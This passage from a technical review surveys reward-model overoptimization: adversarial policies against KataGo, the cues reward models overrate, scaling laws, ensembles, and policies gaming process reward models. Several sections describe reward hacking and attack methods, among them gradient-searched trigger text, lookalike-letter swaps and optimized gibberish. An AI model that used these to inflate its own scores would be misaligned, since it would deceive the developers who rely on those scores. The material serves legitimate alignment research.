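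They also prove that, under assumptions about the network, a large enough $\alpha$ keeps the surrogate from overrating, on average, the designs its training search finds. The proof gives limited assurance in practice, because the method chooses $\alpha$ to meet the margin, and the final search starts from the best past design instead of a random one.

A design gets a high score from the ensemble only if every surrogate rates it highly, so using the ensemble removes many errors peculiar to one model. For the D'Kitty robot, the ensemble closed 63% of the gap between the medians for plain ascent and the conservative method, although the plain result varied a lot between trials. For the ant-like robot it closed only 13%, so the surrogates seem to share most of their errors there. They may all have extended the same trend too far, but the study can't confirm this because it doesn't examine which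 properties of the robots the surrogates overrated.

Trabucco and colleagues call the similarity to adversarial examples superficial. A common defence for image classifiers is to make the output change smoothly, since a tiny change to a photograph shouldn't alter its label. But the true quality of a design can change abruptly. For example, changing a single amino acid can stop a protein from working. A smoother surrogate could therefore be wrong about the designs that matter. Smoothness can still help. Dao and Nguyen (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, added a penalty on the surrogate's sharpness, a measure of how abruptly the model responds to small perturbations. This often improved existing methods, by up to 9.6%.

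Work from 2026 still treats unfamiliar designs as the central difficulty. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) notes that past data may barely cover the region containing the best designs, and lists many proposed remedies, including conservative training and methods that generate promising designs directly. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) takes another approach and focuses on ranking. A surrogate that overrates every design by 5 points has a large prediction error but still ranks the best design first, while a surrogate that is accurate except for overrating one bad design may rank that design first. Training for correct rankings does not penalize the uniform error, but the surrogate can still misrank designs unlike any in the data.

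### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a value network that estimates the probability of winning from any position. The network learns from games KataGo plays against itself. To choose a move, KataGo explores possible continuations and evaluates them with the network. The number of visits measures how much it searches.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to defeat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict the replies, but had no access to the network's parameters.

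An opponent that exploits a value estimate is different from an agent that maximizes it. The adversary tries to win the actual game by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo overrates. A policy trained on a reward model is more like KataGo, which chooses moves that its own network rates highly, but the policy has no opponent trying to make the score wrong. The Go attacks show that a determined search can find serious errors, but not how often an agent would reach such errors just by maximizing the score. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before.

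The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary, which gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary plays Go badly enough that even amateurs beat it.

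KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. Wang and colleagues' paper and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others between them. For each defended program, the researchers either trained the existing adversary further against it or trained a new adversary.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
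|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

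More search makes KataGo harder to beat, because its moves depend less on the network's initial evaluation and more on what follows from each move. But the adversary still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% at 65,536 visits.

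Each defence worked against the attacks the program had trained on. The original adversary won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 network with 32 visits, but further training brought its win rate back to 47% against a much stronger setting. In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo and the adversary against each other. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final program, then beat that program in 81% of games when it used 512 visits. The adversary won only 4% when the program used 4,096 visits, so the defence provided some protection.

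A more recent design combines transformer and convolutional layers to help the network use information from the whole board. *ResTNet* (2024) reports a large drop in the rate of successful ring attacks, from an average of 70.44%. A later version, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), evaluates the design in 720 games against the existing adversary. This is a weaker test than training a new adversary, since KataGo's own defence had also looked strong against the existing one.

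The ring attack works against more than one network. Without further training, the adversary beat two other superhuman programs in 6.1% and 3.5% of games, even though it planned as if they would move like KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program online. Other people have used the strategy against several more programs.

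A predictive cue and a lack of data could both have contributed. KataGo's developer suggested that the network learns a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule works on ordinary groups but fails on large rings. For example, a rule that adds up safe points by passing totals from stone to stone might go round a ring and count the same points twice. He thought the convolutional design, which processes small neighbourhoods of the board, might be responsible. The attack on the vision transformer makes that unlikely. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does and may never encounter positions where its rule fails.

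Adding ring positions helped less than it should have if missing data were the only problem. People find the later versions of the attack about equally easy to defend against, but the networks fail on small variations in the ring or the stones inside it. The experiments don't show whether the networks kept a faulty rule and learned exceptions to it, or learned a better rule that still has gaps. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might eventually work. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find them. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences.

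## Which cues reward models rely on

For most chatbot prompts, no simulator or rulebook can determine which answer is best, so researchers look for the cues a reward model uses by examining how it scores ordinary text before anyone trains a policy against it. Some measure correlations, such as whether longer responses tend to score higher. Others change one cue in a response while keeping the content the same, and measure how much the score changes.

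### Why correlations can mislead

Isolating the effect of a cue requires editing that cue in a response and comparing the scores before and after. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and nothing for length. If 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones are correct, long answers will score 0.6 points higher on average, even though padding an answer wouldn't raise its score.

Edits can mislead too if they change more than the cue. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had a language model edit responses and found that it also corrected typos, although they had told it to change only the cue. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had the language model make those reviews begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The gain came from the corrected spelling, but comparing the two scores would make the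 change of first letter appear responsible.

Their solution is to rewrite every response twice. The language model changed the same review back to begin with a vowel, and it still scored −5.6. The two rewritten versions both have clean spelling, so comparing them gives the right answer, which is zero. For a response $y$ that has the cue, the estimate is

$$\delta = R\left(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\right) - R\left(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\right)$$

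where $x$ is the prompt, $R$ is the reward, $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,0)$ removes the cue and $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,1)$ puts it back. Averaging over many responses gives the effect of the cue. The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions, and that they add to the score separately from the cue. It would overstate the effect of length, for example, if the language model added useful facts whenever it lengthened an answer and dropped them whenever it shortened one.

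### Length

Length is probably the best-known cue. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets and then optimized policies against those models. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers with upvotes from a question-and-answer site, and RLCD contains conversations with preferences that a language model generated.

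| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length for the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the policy's score gain that length doesn't explain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

Length only weakly predicted which response was preferred, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with it. To get the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and compared scores within each band before and after training. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so length accounted for 98% of the gain.

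That figure is rough, because the average WebGPT response grew from 100 to 230 tokens and few length bands contained responses from both before and after training. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting policy, responses grew much less and length accounted for about 85% of the gain. The method also attributes to length the effects of anything that increases with it. If the longer answers contained more information, some of the gain attributed to length would be a real improvement.

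Singhal and colleagues then trained policies with a reward based only on length. Language-model judges preferred these policies' responses to the starting model's 56% to 64% of the time, almost exactly as often as they preferred responses from ordinary training. Even if the judges favour length, that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight responses gave longer answers than the length reward did, yet the judges preferred those answers only 48% of the time.

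Removing the length imbalance from the training data had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter. This eliminated the correlation between score and length on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy fell to 52.6% and 61.9%, perhaps partly because there were fewer pairs to learn from. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. They also found that the reward models were most confident about pairs that fitted the rule "longer is better", and that most of the models' confident mistakes came from following it.

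Reber and colleagues later applied double rewriting to several leading reward models. They found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested, and they think much of the reported length bias may come from how researchers measured it. One of the models had been trained to reduce length bias. It had improved less than the simple comparison suggested, and may have started to penalize complexity instead.

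The policies in the 2023 study still gained most of their score by writing more. But they may also have added content, so it is less certain that the reward models were rewarding length itself.

### Lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to compare reward models with people on five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each cue, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to strengthen the cue, and then rewrite that version to weaken the cue. To add jargon, for example, it might turn a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people compared each pair of rewrites, and the majority decided. Paid raters judged the pairs for every cue except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves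 because many of those questions needed specialist knowledge.

The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, and the models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs.

Jargon produced a much larger gap. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. If these choices were independent, the reward models and people would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half, so the reward models' choices didn't help predict which version people would prefer.

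Reward models and people chose the flattering response at similar overall rates, but they disagreed on 40.6% of individual pairs. Three commercial language models used as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

To see where these tendencies came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the reward models' training data. When only one response was a list, people preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, people preferred it 54.4% of the time. The researchers single out only these two cues as generally preferred in that sample.

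The two results for jargon are consistent. In ordinary data, jargon probably accompanies expertise, so it weakly predicts the better answer. When an edit adds jargon without expertise, people mostly reject it, but the reward models don't reliably distinguish the two cases. The argument from image classifiers predicts this pattern, although the edited pairs and the training data involved different questions and raters.

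The preference for vagueness is harder to explain, because there is no clear evidence that the training data favoured it. The reward models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the researchers on more than half the pairs. The edit may also have changed the layout. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the specific answer is continuous prose and the vague one is a series of short points with headings. If most pairs looked like this, some of the apparent preference for vagueness could be the known preference for lists. Rewriting twice wouldn't correct this, because one rewrite would add the headings and the other would remove them.

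### Repairing the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given cue, had GPT-4o add the cue to the losing response, and kept the original winner. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each cue. For the list and jargon cues, they also added some ordinary conversations.

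Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, but the changes for these two cues and for length were too small to distinguish from chance. In the new pairs, the response with the cue always loses, which is wrong for lists because people like them.

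The test may overstate how well the repair worked, because GPT-4o generated both the new training pairs and the test pairs from similar instructions. The reward models might have learned to recognize GPT-4o's way of adding jargon rather than jargon in general.

One version of the repair, which targeted length, jargon and vagueness together, cut the reward models' rate of choosing jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the rate for people. Their average score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy test for reward models, changed by only about 0.9%. Two reward models can therefore score almost equally on that test while treating jargon very differently.

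### Rewording both responses

Researchers can also look for unwanted cues by changing both responses in a pair and checking whether the reward model still prefers the better one. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench pairs and tested ten leading models. Most of the changes should not change the ranking, so a drop in accuracy suggests that a model relied on something other than the content.

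Paraphrasing the prompt and both responses lowered the accuracy of two leading reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B from 91% to 75% and InternLM2-20B from 88% to 80%. A language model did the paraphrasing, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand, so some paraphrases may have reduced a real difference in quality between the responses. The drop also doesn't show which words or phrases mattered.

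In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one puts it under a heading, so a model could get all these pairs right from the format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, while InternLM2-20B's barely changed. So the Skywork model used the format, but it must also have used the content, or its accuracy would have fallen much further.

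In a test on computer programs, researchers added the comment "bad" after each line of the correct program and "good" after each line of the incorrect one. Comments don't change what a program does, but the Skywork model's accuracy fell from 93% to 22%. The least affected of the ten models fell from 98% to 63%.

These drops varied so much in size between models that their ranking changed. The conventional reward model with the highest accuracy before a change lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes. A reward model's RewardBench score is therefore a poor guide to how much it relies on surface cues.

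### Looking inside reward models

Editing can test only cues that someone has thought of. Researchers have also looked for cues inside reward models with sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into features, as in the superposition experiments on ResNet-18. *SAFER* (2025) used one to find features related to safety, then tested those features by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) built a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so researchers can trace each score to a few features.

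Some of the features researchers have found look reassuring. *SparseRM* (2025) identified the ten features of a language model that best separated preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Four of them concerned whether a statement is correct, including one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks".

But a feature with a plausible description may measure something else. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, 2026) used rewards from reinforcement learning to choose the data for a sparse autoencoder. Some of the autoencoder's features separated good solutions from bad ones, apparently by reasoning quality, but most of that separation reflected whether the solution was complete. Three surface cues alone (length, a finished block of reasoning and a boxed answer) ranked a good solution above a bad one 70% of the time. The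 box by itself would give about 65%, since it appeared in 99% of good solutions and 69% of bad ones.

Nagilla's rewards may not have come from a learned reward model, so the result is mainly a warning about the method. If complete solutions are usually better, a feature that tracks completeness can easily be mistaken for one that tracks reasoning.

### What researchers know about each cue

The table summarizes these results. The first column of answers covers ordinary pairs of responses. Its percentages show how often the response with more of the cue won, and they don't depend on any trained model. The percentages for length come from the WebGPT and Stack data.

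| Cue | Does it predict people's choices? | Can it change without changing quality? | Do people agree with the reward model when it alone changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Weakly (56% to 60%) | Partly, since padding can annoy readers | Often not |
| List format | Yes (65.5%) | Usually | Mostly |
| Jargon | Weakly (54.4%) | Partly, since it can confuse readers | No |
| Flattery | No clear sign | Yes | Similar overall, but they differ on 41% of pairs |
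| Vagueness | No clear sign | No, since detail is lost | No |
| Boxed answer in mathematics | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| "Good" and "bad" comments in programs | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Lookalike letters from other alphabets | Unknown | Yes, for a human reader | No, since people can't see the change |

Jargon comes closest to a predictive cue that an optimizer could exploit. It helps a little in predicting preferences on ordinary data, is easy to add, and raises some reward model scores even when people think it makes the answer worse. Lists are different because a policy that used more of them would be giving raters what they like, at least until the lists became excessive.

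### Cues that people can't read

Most of the cues in the table are visible and have names, so researchers can ask raters about each one, which they can't do for a faint texture in a photograph. Changing a readable cue can also take one large edit, such as turning a paragraph into a list, instead of thousands of tiny ones. People have their own preferences about lists and jargon, so a higher score for a readable cue isn't necessarily a mistake.

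Swapping in lookalike letters is the nearest equivalent to an adversarial attack on an image. Wu and colleagues replaced ordinary letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e". Readers can't see the difference, but the Skywork model's accuracy fell from 90% to 59%, not far above guessing. But such letters presumably almost never appear in ordinary answers, so they are unlikely to predict which answer people prefer. They seem to lower accuracy by making the text harder for the model to process, rather than by exploiting a pattern it learned from preferences.

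In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) show that optimized gibberish can outscore good answers on a top-ranked reward model, although random text scores low. They don't show that anything in the gibberish predicts people's choices.

We don't yet know whether reward models rely on predictive cues that people can't understand. Studies of edited pairs can't settle the question, because researchers have to name a cue before they can edit it. Sparse autoencoders could in principle find such cues, but researchers tend to report the features they can describe. *SAFER*, for instance, kept only the features with the highest rating for relevance to safety.

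Researchers could run a more direct test modeled on the fixed-shift set. They would take ordinary pairs of responses and make small wording changes to the worse one until a trained reward model scored it above the better one. They would keep only the changes that made no difference to readers, label the worse response as the winner, and train a new reward model on the result. If the new model learned only from what readers can see, it would usually choose the worse response in ordinary pairs. If it chose the better one more than half the time, the changes must have carried information that readers had missed about people's preferences.

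## What optimizers find when they push on a reward model

An optimizer can find cues that nobody thought to edit, because it tries many responses and reinforces whatever scores highly. A higher score can come from a better answer or from a weakness in the reward model, so researchers need a separate measure of quality.

### A large reward model in place of people

Having people judge responses at every stage of optimization would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They called it the gold model and treated its score as true quality.

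"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used one reward model, called the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. It set 10% aside for testing and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. It then optimized a policy against each smaller model, either with reinforcement learning or by drawing $n$ responses and keeping the best. With both methods, the gold model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

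Gao and colleagues found a formula for each curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy, the gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the curve bends down. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

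Keeping the best of $n$ responses gives a divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for $n = 10$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, which are illustrative values rather than fitted ones. The gold score would then be 0.90 for $n = 10$, 1.25 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 1.16 for $n = 60{,}000$. It would peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, which corresponds to $n \approx 1{,}400$.

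The best-of-$n$ formula is more convincing than most fitted curves because Gao and colleagues chose it when they had results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One question in the study was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model with 12 million parameters ranked the responses. The best of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the small model and 0.48 with the gold model. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored 0.90 with the small model but −0.34 with the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.95 with the small model and 0.55 with the gold model. Both models therefore scored the pothole response higher than "A sponge", which most people would call the right answer.

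Gao and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this design. It treats whatever the gold model rewards as quality, so the curves can't include any harm from cues that human raters wrongly reward. The curves measure only how far the small models depart from the gold one.

### The effect of size and data

Larger reward models were overoptimized less. The coefficients changed smoothly with parameter count, and the peak gold score rose. More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, although the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly beat guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684, but 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Zhang and colleagues wrongly cite the study as showing that overoptimization gets worse with larger reward models and more data.

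A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from a higher level. The divergence at which its gold score peaked and the gap between the two reward models' scores were both almost the same as for a smaller policy.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ to produce the same changes in score, so divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

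### Why the gold score falls

Normally distributed error that is independent of quality would not explain the fall in quality, because quality would keep rising with the score, only more slowly, as in the analysis by Kwa and colleagues.

Gao and colleagues expect that the fall comes mostly from responses unlike those in the training comparisons. Their example is a reward model that has learned that longer answers are better, which may be true of every answer in the training data but not of much longer ones. The optimizer would then have pushed a predictive cue beyond the range where it holds. But Gao and colleagues didn't examine which properties of the responses changed, and the curves would look similar if the policy had exploited accidental defects of each small model.

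### What later studies confirmed and changed

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall in other settings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that it also occurs with direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to the survey, the pattern is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that choose among sampled responses.

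Retraining the reward model on fresh labels helps less each time. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a run into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score if the coefficients stayed the same. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from eight to sixteen. They didn't test this prediction, but the survey also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

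The 2022 study had no clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large set of possible responses whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that has seen $M$ comparisons and may diverge by at most $K$ from its starting point can improve average quality by no more than

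$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With $p = 1$ and no tight limit on divergence, the ceiling is $3.77\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and $5.16\sigma$ for 300,000. So 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%.

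They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and small models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of the logarithm of $M$, even when noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest model, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the gains from extra data were clearly very slow.

The theory explains how far quality can rise, but not why it falls. It also treats responses as unrelated, so comparing two of them gives no information about a third. A real reward model learns cues that apply across responses, and we can't identify those cues from the close fit. Aouad and colleagues tested only selecting and reweighting existing responses, not training a policy.

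### Accurate judges that train worse policies

A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is at best a rough guide to how well it will perform under optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss performed equally well under best-of-1,000 selection, regardless of their size and amount of data. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that more accurate models could be worse to optimize against.

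The reward models were language models that read two stories and picked the better one. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, models that reasoned before answering were more accurate than those that answered immediately. But when used to train story-writing policies, the models that answered immediately gave better results in seven of eight matched settings.

Training a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, but the trained judge was a better optimization target only for a short run. A policy optimized against it reached a rating of 803 from the gold model, then fell to 501 by step 460. At the same step, a policy optimized against the untrained judge was rated 542.

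However, the gold model may have favoured judges that answer immediately, because it was one of them and Raychev and colleagues had trained it by the same method as the judges that did well. Those judges could share some of its errors, which it would score as quality. A limited check with a different learned judge was inconclusive. This possible bias weakens the claim that judges that answer immediately are better, but the trained reasoning judge's decline is harder to dismiss because both policies in that comparison used reasoning judges.

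Overoptimization also affects recent, larger policies. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter policy on two tasks. In clinical counselling, its score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, even though the reward model's score kept rising. In creative writing, the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8.

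The policy also became repetitive. By the end of training, about 60% of its counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Perhaps science fiction won more votes in the training data, which would make it a predictive cue. But part of the problem would remain even if the reward model judged single stories perfectly. Any one of these stories may be good, and a model that scores each story separately can't penalize the policy for writing the same kind every time.

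### Errors that several reward models share

One reward model may overrate a response that another scores accurately, so developers sometimes optimize against several at once. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied when this works. They trained five language models from scratch, identical except for their random seeds, then made five reward models from each by varying the seed for preference training, for a total of 25 per task and size.

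The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary pairs, but that accuracy left much of their behaviour undetermined. At the largest size, for example, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made such disagreements worse.

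An ensemble combines the scores of several models, for instance by averaging them. When the researchers used the largest models to select summaries, a single model's choice beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models with the same pretraining reached 87.3%, and one whose models had different pretraining reached 90%. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining also had the fewest cases where quality fell as the reward rose.

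A simple model shows what averaging can and can't fix. Suppose the score of reward model $k$ is

$$r_k = q + c + e_k$$

where $q$ is quality, $c$ is an error that all the models share and $e_k$ is an error of that model alone. If a confident tone adds 1.5 points in all five models, it adds 1.5 points to their average. If an odd phrase adds 2 points in just one of them, it adds only 0.4 to the average, and nothing to an ensemble that takes the lowest score. The optimizer then has little reason to use the phrase but as much reason as before to use the tone.

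Shared errors therefore suggest a cause in the data, since all five models learned from the same comparisons, while an error in only one model suggests an accident of its training. The exceptions are the same as for the reaction score on images. The models could share a defect that came from their common design or web text, and a real pattern in the data could cause disagreement if only some of the models relied on it.

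Eisenstein and colleagues found five behaviours that every member of an ensemble rewarded. The first three come from models trained on preferences, and the other two from models trained to judge whether a source supports a summary.

| Behaviour | In the preference data | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in list format | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers | About 50% with the ensemble |
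| Long summaries | Preferred ones slightly longer | About twice as long |
| Summaries that copy the source | Slightly more copying in preferred ones | About twice as much copying |
| Short summaries | No preference data | Rapid fall in length |
| Summaries without numbers | No preference data | Rapid fall in the use of numbers |

Length and copying were weak predictive cues that the optimizer exaggerated. Lists don't fit this pattern, because they were equally common in preferred and rejected answers. They might help predict preferences for certain prompts or in combination with other cues, but the models' shared design or pretraining could also explain the shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy reached responses far from the training data, where all the models made the same error. So researchers can't always find the source of a shared error by counting cues in the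 preference data.

The last two behaviours have a simpler explanation. A short summary with no numbers contains fewer claims that could be false, so it may deserve a higher score for factual accuracy. The mistake was to use factual accuracy as the only measure of quality.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* had reached a more favorable conclusion about ensembles, but it relied on labels from a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their tasks and found more failures. When used as the evaluator, a larger reward model trained on the same preferences detected less overoptimization than a separate language model not trained on them. An evaluator that shares the reward model's errors can miss the ones the policy exploits.

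### Scores for steps of reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not just the finished response. Developers use such models to train systems to solve mathematics problems whose final answers can be checked independently.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested how well these models hold up under increasing pressure. The researchers began with simple edits. Rewording a solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests the models are not very sensitive to style. But the models also missed serious errors. When a solution was paired with the wrong question, its score from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model typically fell by about 0.8, but its score from a Qwen model of the same size hardly changed.

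Next, they used the models' gradients to search for short sequences of text that raised the scores of faulty solutions. Against a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, a sequence optimized on eight solutions raised the average score of eight new ones from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's average score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen model's fell slightly. The sequences that worked were mostly formatting and connecting words common in mathematical writing. These may well accompany good solutions in ordinary data, but the study didn't measure how well they predict correctness.

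Finally, they trained a small language model on problems from a difficult mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

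That sentence contains no mathematical error. The Qwen model was trained to find the first wrong step in a solution, so the high score it gave is arguably correct for that task. As with the short summaries, the score measured the absence of mistakes, and the policy avoided mistakes by adding nothing to the solution.

To measure the role of style with the Skywork model, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the policy before training. Style therefore accounted for

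$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = 43\%$$

of the gain. The other 57% survived rewording but needn't reflect better reasoning. It could come from anything that rewording leaves in place, such as the number of steps or the use of elaborate methods, and accuracy remained very low.

Rewording caused a much larger drop here than in the first test. We would expect this if optimization had found stylistic cues that ordinary rewording rarely changes. However, the first test used the larger Skywork model, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

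The policy was also very weak. With 1.5 billion parameters, it could solve few of these problems, so training had hardly any correct solutions to reinforce. The study shows that a policy can get high scores with almost no correct answers, but the same reward models might still help a stronger policy that often solves the problems.

### High scores for meaningless text

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce gibberish that a chosen reward model would score highly. The attack needed only the scores the reward model returned. Their main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, an accuracy test for reward models.

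| Text scored | Average score, Llama-based reward model | Average score, Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from GPT-5 | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Optimized gibberish, first method | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Optimized gibberish, second method | +43.78 | +14.81 |

With the second method, all 800 gibberish responses tested on the Llama-based reward model scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The average gap was 26.3 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size would mean odds of about 260 billion to one in favor of a person preferring the gibberish.

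The random tokens served as a control, and their low scores show that the reward models don't overrate everything unfamiliar. Only a search guided by the scores found the text that they overrate.

Zhang and colleagues applied no penalty for drifting from the starting policy and deliberately searched outside normal language, so an ordinary training run would be much less likely to find such text. Their result shows how wrong a reward model can be, but it doesn't measure how often policies exploit the error.

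### Does the text transfer?

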